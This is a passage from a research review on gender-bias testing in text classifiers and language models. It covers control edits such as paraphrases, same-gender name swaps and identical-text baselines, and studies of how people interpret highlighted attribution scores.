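A one-sided paired t-test checks whether the average of Δ is above zero. Both edits apply to the same text, so pairing also helps with undecided classifiers, whose probabilities shift after almost any edit.

### What survives the comparison

The researchers used this test to re-examine MedPerturb, a set of 100 clinical descriptions. The MedPerturb paper had reported that changes in gender and style influenced language models more than they influenced human experts. For each patient, a model answers three yes-or-no questions about whether the patient can manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needs resources such as laboratory tests. One edit swapped the patient's gender and another removed it. A third added uncertain phrases such as "maybe", and a fourth added colourful language such as "really" and exclamations.

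The researchers ran 120 tests against the matched paraphrases, covering four edits, three questions, five measures and two Llama models. Only five tests were significant after correction for multiple testing. All five concerned colourful language in the smaller model, and none concerned gender.

This doesn't show that the models ignored gender. A hundred descriptions are too few to reveal a small effect, and paraphrasing a medical text can change its emphasis, which makes the comparison stricter than intended. The test can detect a large effect, but that is little evidence that it can detect a small one. When the researchers asked "Is this patient male?", gender swaps changed 87 per cent of the smaller model's answers and 96 per cent of the larger one's, far more than the paraphrases did.

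A paraphrase can also match a gender swap in size without having a consistent direction. To study direction, the researchers turned to a collection of online biographies that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, had assembled to study gender bias in occupation classification. They took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, and had two Qwen3 models choose the profession. The output was the logit for "professor" minus the logit for "nurse". They then fitted the formula

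Δᵢ = β · dᵢ + εᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the output for the gender-swapped biography minus the output for the paraphrase, and εᵢ is the remaining error. The variable dᵢ is 1 if the swap turned a man into a woman and −1 if it did the reverse. The coefficient β was −0.52 for the smaller model and −0.49 for the larger one, so making the subject female lowered the output by about half a logit. This effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. Swapping in both directions strengthens the result because any shift common to all swaps cancels in β.

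This bias was barely visible in the predicted labels. Gender swaps changed the larger model's predictions only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did, because the outputs typically varied by 15 to 20 logits from one biography to the next.

The paper also tested 70 scenarios about decisions such as loans or jobs. Describing a person as female instead of male raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 0.33 on average, and describing them as non-binary raised it by 0.70. Neither effect could be distinguished from the effect of paraphrasing. However, the comparison measured only the size of the changes, not their direction, so it doesn't rule out a small but consistent preference.

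### Two names of the same gender

Swapping a name for another of the same gender is a different kind of control. *Counter-GAP* (Xie, Kocijan and colleagues, 2023) applies it to coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. They collected passages from fiction, each with two male names, two female names and an ambiguous pronoun, and made three more versions of each. One version exchanges the two male names and exchanges the two female names. The other two swap the gender of everyone in the passage, with the names assigned in two different ways. The dataset contains 1,002 such groups of four.

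For each pair of versions, a model is inconsistent if it resolves the pronoun correctly in one and wrongly in the other. Xie and colleagues calculate the share of inconsistent pairs across genders and within each gender, and subtract:

ΔI = I(across) − I(within)

| Model | Across genders | Within a gender | ΔI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT-base | 20.8% | 16.0% | 4.8 |
| BERT-large | 12.6% | 10.3% | 2.3 |
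| SpanBERT-base | 13.6% | 11.1% | 2.5 |
| SpanBERT-large | 7.5% | 6.0% | 1.5 |

The percentage-point differences are all statistically significant. But in every model, swapping names within a gender produced more than three quarters as much inconsistency as changing gender did. A study without this control would have greatly overstated the effect of gender.

The measure also captures gender differences that cancel out when accuracy is averaged across passages. BERT-large's accuracy on male and female pronouns differed by 0.5 percentage points, which wasn't significant. Its mistakes still depended on gender, because it did better on the male version of some passages and the female version of others.

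ΔI may still include some effect of wording, because a gender swap is a larger edit than exchanging two male names. It changes words such as "he", "himself" and "lady" as well as names. A matched paraphrase controls for the size of the edit, and a second name controls for the effect of particular names on the model. A study that swaps both names and pronouns would benefit from both controls.

### The same text twice

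The simplest control compares two identical texts. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models assign an urgency level from 1 to 5 to descriptions of emergency patients. They swapped the patient's gender and first name in 9,346 descriptions. In a separate condition, they removed the name, age and gender from both versions and replaced pronouns with "they". Nothing else differed between the versions, so this should have made the two texts identical.

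| Model | Levels changed, gender swap | Levels changed, details removed | Female-to-male ratio, gender swap | Female-to-male ratio, details removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.99 |

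The ratio compares how often the female version received the less urgent level with how often the male version did. Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender, because each changed more than 5 per cent of its answers. They had chosen this threshold in advance as the limit of random variation, and when 500 descriptions were repeated in Gemini, only 0.4 per cent of the answers changed. But DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron changed their answers about as often, or more often, when there was no gender left to swap. Random variation could therefore account for most of their changed answers, although removing the age may also have made the cases harder to judge.

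DeepSeek's ratio is much stronger evidence. It fell from 2.15 to 1.00 when the personal details were removed, so the model did tend to treat women as less urgent cases. A further test compared two edits: replacing the name with another of the same gender, and changing the gender but keeping the name. The edits changed similar shares of DeepSeek's answers, 9.9 and 11.0 per cent, but the ratio was 1.02 for the name change and 1.57 for the gender change.

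### Control edits for attribution scores

These studies compare outputs, not attribution scores, but their controls also work for attribution differences. For a paraphrase control, a researcher computes the scores for the original, the gender-swapped copy and a matched paraphrase, then measures how far each edit moves the scores. The measurement should include only words that neither edit changes. Suppose, as an invented example, that the L1 distances for five texts are as follows:

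| Text | Gender swap | Paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

Swapping gender words moves the attribution scores by an average distance of 0.28, and paraphrasing moves them by 0.25, so most of the movement is what any small edit would cause. The difference between the two is not significant in a paired test (t = 1.43, below the 2.13 needed with five texts). These results are therefore not good evidence that the classifier processes the two genders differently.

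The within-gender control can be applied to a single word. In another invented example, two classifiers give "furious" these scores in the sentence "___ was furious":

| Classifier | Anna | Maria | Peter | Thomas | Average difference across genders | Average difference within a gender |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

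Subtracting the within-gender difference leaves an excess of 0.20 in classifier A and −0.15 in classifier B. In B, the score depends more on the particular name than on its gender. A researcher who compared only Anna with Thomas would find a difference of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in B, and might suspect both of gender bias. A real study would need far more than four names, but the calculation would be the same.

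A control edit can show that a gender swap changes the attribution scores more than other edits do. This doesn't establish that the scores are faithful, because an attribution method that favours "she" over "he" would produce the same result.

### Clues that a word swap leaves in place

Control edits deal with changes that a swap makes by accident. A swap can also change too little, because a text may reveal someone's gender without using a gendered word. In their study of 397,340 biographies from 28 occupations, De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguished between what a classifier would predict if the same biography used pronouns of the other gender and what it would predict if the person were of the other gender. A word swap shows only the first, because the second would require changing everything else in the text that is related to gender.

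De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms". This changed 5.5 per cent of the predictions of a classifier based only on which words occurred, 12.2 per cent for one that averaged word embeddings, and 4.6 per cent for a neural network. They didn't swap "husband" or "mother", so "She lives with her husband" would become "He lives with his husband", which changes the person's apparent sexual orientation as well as their gender.

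They then deleted the names, pronouns and titles and trained new classifiers to predict gender from what remained. They used equal numbers of women and men from each occupation so that the classifiers couldn't use occupation as a clue to gender. The classifiers were right 65.5 and 68.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The most revealing words included "women", "husband" and "mother", but so many others were related to gender that deleting them all wasn't feasible. The deletions reduced the differences in accuracy between women and men, though large ones remained for some occupations.

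Current language models can pick up similar clues in résumés. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups. None of the 4,000 resulting versions named the candidate. The models nevertheless identified the intended gender with F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. For Gemini 3 Flash, the score depended on how many kinds of clue were present:

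| Information added to the résumé | F1 score for gender |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.86 |
| All four, including hobbies | 0.98 |

The clues also affected hiring decisions. When 18 models scored the résumés one at a time, those with male-associated details ranked about one place higher out of eight than those with female-associated details in all four ethnic groups. In direct comparisons with a résumé that had no such details, the male versions did better among Chinese and Caucasian candidates but worse among Indian and Malay ones.

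These figures probably overstate how easily models recognise gender in real résumés, because Tan and colleagues chose stereotypical details, such as building computers for men and baking for women. Some details may also be relevant to a job. A robotics club suggests technical interest, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a preference for men. Tan and colleagues doubt that job relevance explains all of the results, since the groups ranked similarly in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations.

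A swap of names and pronouns would change nothing in such a résumé. The score gap and every attribution difference would be zero, even if the model ranked the candidate lower because of a hobby associated with women. Attribution scores for the original text include the hobby, but sensitive-token reliance would not count it because "baking" isn't on any list of gendered words. A researcher would have to recognise the hobby as a clue to gender and test it with a separate edit.

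### Swaps that produce implausible texts

Some swaps produce descriptions of people who couldn't exist, such as a man in labour. A classifier's response to such a description may be as arbitrary as its response to a fully masked sentence. Young and Matthews excluded 4,577 obstetric visits from their data for this reason. They also left 22 of their 9,368 descriptions without a swapped copy because the complaint concerned pregnancy or an organ such as the prostate or an ovary.

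Young and Matthews kept each patient's medication unchanged, so a swapped description could still mention a drug that doctors rarely prescribe to that gender. Even a plausible swap may change the likely diagnosis, which could medically justify a different level of urgency.

Xie and colleagues relied partly on human readers to catch such cases. They took their passages mainly from fiction, where changing a character's gender seldom contradicts a historical fact, and discarded any that readers found contrary to common knowledge. They also discarded a whole group of four if readers disagreed about whom the pronoun referred to in the different versions. Such exclusions make the remaining comparisons cleaner but remove the texts in which gender matters most.

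### Changing gender inside the model

Instead of editing the text, a researcher can edit the model's internal representation of it. Lemberger and Saillenfest, in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, start from BERT's final embedding of the marker that represents the whole text. They split it into two parts. One contains all the information that a linear classifier could use to predict gender, which for two genders is a single number along one direction. The rest of the embedding, r, stays the same. They replace the gender part with

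new gender part = W · r + b

where W and b come from a regression on texts about the other gender. Suppose that the gender part of a woman's biography is 0.8, and that men's biographies with a similar r typically have −0.5. The method replaces 0.8 with −0.5 and runs the classifier on the result. This avoids an impossible text, because there is no new text.

Lemberger and Saillenfest compared the method with real word swaps on artificial sentences about people's moods. They trained one classifier on data in which mood was unrelated to gender, and another on data in which most of the joyful sentences were about women. The table shows how far each kind of edit moved the predicted probabilities on average, on a scale from 0 to 1:

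| Training data | Word swap | Edited representation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mood unrelated to gender | 0.159 | 0.013 |
| Joy mostly about women | 0.225 | 0.280 |

Word swaps had a substantial effect on the first classifier, even though its training data did not associate gender with mood. This fits the argument of *Compared to What?*, since the swaps changed the wording and editing the representation did not. But the representation edit may also have missed a real effect, because it changes only the information that a linear classifier can find. The two kinds of edit led to the same predicted mood for 83 per cent of the sentences in the first case and 72 per cent in the second.

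On the biographies, Lemberger and Saillenfest recovered eight of the ten most frequent confusions, such as classifying female surgeons as physicians, that De-Arteaga and colleagues had found with word swaps. But editing the final embedding produces only a score gap, not a second set of words whose attribution scores a researcher could compare with those of the first.

Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, convert such edited representations back into text. A researcher can then see which words changed and learn which features the model uses to represent gender. The researcher could also compute attribution scores for the new text, but its words may no longer line up with the original's, and then the scores can't be subtracted position by position. If the edit changes a doctor's specialty as well as her gender, the difference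 in scores includes the effect of the specialty.

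## What people do with highlighted words

People usually see attribution scores as coloured words, with a stronger colour for a higher score. Someone checking a classifier for gender bias would compare the colours in the two versions of a sentence. Even if the scores are faithful, they may misread the colours or draw the wrong conclusion from them.

### Words that people would have chosen

Jeyaraj and Delany (2025), in *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations*, tested whether attribution methods pick the same words as people. They trained a BERT classifier to recognise gender stereotypes in short statements. The statements came from a dataset that Jeyaraj and Delany (2024) had built for *An Explainable Approach to Understanding Gender Stereotype Text*, using the reasons crowd workers gave for calling a description of a person stereotypical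 or not. For each of 1,371 stereotypes that the classifier had recognised, three annotators marked the words that made them see a stereotype.

The Jaccard index measures how far two sets of words, A and B, overlap:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If people mark "women" and "emotional", and a method picks these two words plus "leaders" and "effective", the index is 2/4 = 0.5. Jeyaraj and Delany repeated the comparison for hate speech and for film reviews. The table uses the words that at least two of the three annotators had marked:

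| Task | LIME | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | Attention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Hate speech | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Positive reviews | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Negative reviews | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The film-review classifier had the lowest agreement with people but the highest accuracy of the three, with F1 scores of about 0.87, compared with 0.71 for stereotypes. Jeyaraj and Delany attribute the low agreement to the task's subjectivity, since the annotators also disagreed with each other most about reviews. The length of the reviews probably contributed too. If annotators agree on four words in a long review and a method picks forty, the index can't exceed 0.1.

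For stereotypes, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and attention picked surprisingly similar words, with overlaps of 93 to 96 per cent, although studies that compare the scores themselves often find large disagreements. The cut-offs may explain this agreement. Jeyaraj and Delany tuned each method's cut-off to match the human choices, but all the methods still picked more words than people did. In a short statement, a low cut-off selects most of the available words whatever their exact scores.

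The methods rarely picked "he" or "she", but this is weak evidence about pronouns because the researchers had discarded the scores of stopwords, very common words that normally include pronouns. The reported share of gendered words is also hard to interpret. "Woman", "men", "man" and "male" made up 84 per cent of the words that all three annotators marked, yet the paper gives the share of non-gendered words as 87 per cent. The two figures are compatible only if the second counts each distinct word once. The finding that over 95 per cent of the words the methods picked were non-gendered may come from the same kind of count.

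Agreement with people measures plausibility, which *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) defines as whether an explanation appears convincing to humans. Faithfulness is a separate property. Most people would mark only "furious" as the reason to call "She was furious" negative. A method that highlighted only "furious" would agree with them perfectly, but it would leave out the toy classifier's use of "she". A faithful method would highlight both words, which would lower its Jaccard index to 0.5. In a search for bias, the words that people would not choose are often the important ones, such as the message headers that LIME highlighted for the classifier of posts about religion.

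Plausible words can also be faithful if a model uses the same evidence as people. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) measured plausibility and faithfulness separately and found that the words people marked strongly affected models' ability to give the right answer. But agreement with people doesn't by itself show that an explanation is faithful. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes the same point about explanations written in sentences, which may give a convincing reason that wasn't the source of the decision.

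### How readers misread colours

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) asked whether people take the intended information from the colours. They showed 50 crowd workers 150 short English reviews each, with words in various shades of red. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how important a given word had been to a sentiment model. The shades were random, so the researchers could compare ratings of very different words with the same shade.

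The shade had by far the largest influence on the ratings, as it should. But longer words also seemed more important to participants, up to about eight letters, possibly because their coloured area is larger. Words in long sentences and words surrounded by darker ones got lower ratings. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, which suggests that participants partly reported what they themselves considered important. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because it was unclear why a full stop would matter.

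Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, and then with 60 people and real Integrated Gradients scores for English reviews. Word length distorted the ratings in all three studies. Sentence length and a word's rank by shade within its sentence each distorted them in two. In the third study, each participant also saw some sentences with a bar above each word instead of a coloured background. The bars removed the effect of word length but not that of rank.

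Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, later collected ratings from 100 people for 150 other sentences, taken from Wikipedia. Of these people, 64 saw random scores and 36 saw SHAP values. Word length and capitalisation again affected the ratings. With random scores, however, sentence length and rank had no significant effect, so the evidence for these two is weaker.

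Jacovi and colleagues also found that the shade of a neighbouring word affects how important a word seems. With random scores, a dark "New" could make a moderately shaded "York" seem more important, because the two words form a phrase. A dark neighbour from outside the phrase made a word seem less important. With SHAP values, the neighbour on the right had the clearer effect within phrases, and it could raise or lower the rating. It would therefore be hard to correct for neighbours with a simple rule.

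### Judging bias from highlights

Wang and colleagues carried out a small test of whether highlights help people detect bias. They had found that some attribution scores predict the effect of a swap, and wanted to know whether people could use the same information. Six annotators read 48 online comments that mentioned race, half classified by BERT and half by Qwen3-4B, all of them correctly. The annotators first judged each comment's toxicity themselves. They then saw highlights from three attribution methods and rated, from 1 to 5, how easy each was to interpret and how much the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Wang and colleagues correlated the bias ratings with the measured effect of swapping the racial group:

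| Method | Correlation with the swap's effect | Ease of interpretation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Occlusion, absolute values | 0.43 | 2.92 |
| Attention | 0.40 | 2.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.34 | 2.78 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.25 | 2.52 |
| Input times gradient, L2 norm | 0.12 | 3.18 |
| Input times gradient, mean | −0.08 | 2.44 |

The annotators found the L2 norm of input times gradient the easiest to interpret, but it hardly helped them find the predictions that a swap would change. Attention was the hardest to interpret and gave one of the highest correlations. When Wang and colleagues kept only the highlights rated at least 3 for interpretability, the correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.14 for attention and rose from 0.34 to 0.40 for signed occlusion.

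Four of the six annotators said unsigned highlights helped them more because they contained less noise. The occlusion results slightly support this, since the unsigned version did better than the signed one.

With 48 texts, a correlation of 0.28 or more in either direction would occur by chance about once in twenty studies, so the differences between the best methods mean little. The higher correlations are encouraging, but they don't show how much the highlights added, because the study had no group that judged bias without them. Some comments may have looked likely to provoke a biased prediction from their wording alone. The study also included no comments that tested gender.

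### Highlights and decisions about people

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) describes a larger experiment on what people do when highlights reveal gendered words. The researchers randomly divided 600 people into three groups. Everyone read the same 14 short biographies, each with a model's recommendation, and decided whether the person described was a professor or a teacher. They earned a small bonus for each correct answer. One group saw no highlights. Another saw words relevant to the job highlighted, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The third saw words associated with gender highlighted, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also "dance" and "engineering".

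Schoeffer and colleagues produced the highlights by applying LIME to two real models, each trained on only one of the two vocabularies. They chose logistic regressions so that the highlights would be faithful. They selected biographies for which the two models gave the same recommendation, so any difference between the two highlighted groups came from the highlights and not from the quality of the advice.

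The recommendations were wrong for six of the 14 people: three women professors whom the models called teachers and three men teachers whom they called professors. All six errors followed the stereotype. The gaps below are the differences between women's and men's error rates in the participants' final decisions:

| | No highlights | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
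| Perceived fairness, from 1 to 5 | not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gap among professors called teachers | 19.3 points | larger | 9.7 points |
| Gap among teachers called professors | 19.0 points | larger | smaller |

Participants considered the model that used gendered words much less fair than the one that used job-related words, and they overrode its recommendations more often. With that model, the gap in errors about professors fell by half compared with the group that saw no highlights. When the model used job-related words, participants accepted more of the recommendations that fitted the stereotype, and both gaps grew.

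However, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw gendered highlights became more willing to reject the recommendation "teacher" for a woman, whether she was a teacher or a professor, so they corrected some errors and introduced others. Following every recommendation would have made 57 per cent of decisions correct, about the same as the participants achieved.

The fairer outcome therefore depended on the choice of biographies. Because the models' errors followed the stereotype, rejecting stereotypical recommendations tended to narrow the gap between the error rates for women and men. If the model had already corrected for the stereotype, the same behaviour could have widened the gap. In the earlier example of recommendation letters, a reader who overrode the classifier because it used gender would have undone a correct adjustment.

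Fairness ratings were an equally poor guide to the recommendations. On these 14 biographies, the two models made identical errors about women and men, yet participants rated the one with job-related highlights a point fairer. A company could exploit this by highlighting harmless words to make its model seem fairer. Participants who rated the model least fair overrode 52 per cent of its recommendations, compared with 31 per cent among those who rated it most fair, but they were no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. The fairness questions came after the task, so some participants may have called the model unfair because they had often disagreed with it.

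Highlighting gender doesn't always lead to more equal decisions. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) studied people who made predictions about applicants with help from a biased model. Where the model used gender directly, many participants who saw explanations wrote that they had tried to ignore gender, and some did correct the model's bias. But overall, the explanations made the predictions for women and men less equal.

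### Two highlighted sentences side by side

None of these experiments asked people to compare a sentence with its gender-swapped version, but their results suggest several ways it could go wrong. The first involves the colour scale. With Shapley values, "furious" scores 2.5 in the toy classifier's "She was furious" and 2.0 in "He was furious". If a program gives the highest score in each sentence the darkest shade, "furious" looks the same in both. On a shared scale, the second "furious" is 80 per cent as intense as the first. Jacovi and colleagues used a shared scale for their SHAP values, dividing all of them by the largest value in the data.

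Gendered words often differ in length, which can mislead readers even when both inputs are shaded on the same scale. "Husband" is longer than "wife", so it may seem more important at the same shade. Bars of equal width would avoid this. The effect of neighbouring words is harder to avoid. If "woman" is darker than "man", a reader may judge "angry" differently in "angry woman" and "angry man", even though "angry" has the same shade in both. Printing the scores would let the reader check whether they differ.

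Readers may also take a highlight as a comment on the sentence instead of the classifier. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, some participants used highlighted words to judge the review itself. The great majority disliked the highlights, and one asked for a short note explaining why each word was relevant. Someone who sees "she" highlighted in a dark color might conclude that the sentence is sexist, when the score is only meant to describe the classifier's response to the word.

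For some tasks, highlights help people read the text. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) describes people checking statements against confidentiality agreements, with highlights from input times gradient. About half used the highlights to find the relevant clauses, and only 7 per cent found them unhelpful. Highlights don't need to be faithful for this use because the reader can check the clause directly, but a reader can't tell from a sentence alone whether "she" affected a classifier.

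Comparing the classifier's outputs for both versions shows how much the gender swap changed its prediction. *NoMatterXAI* (2024) includes a questionnaire without highlights, in which respondents read how often a hate speech detector's decisions stayed the same after gender swaps and judge which of two systems is fairer. A display for a single pair could print the classifier's two probabilities above the coloured words, so that readers see the size of the gap before interpreting the shade of "she".
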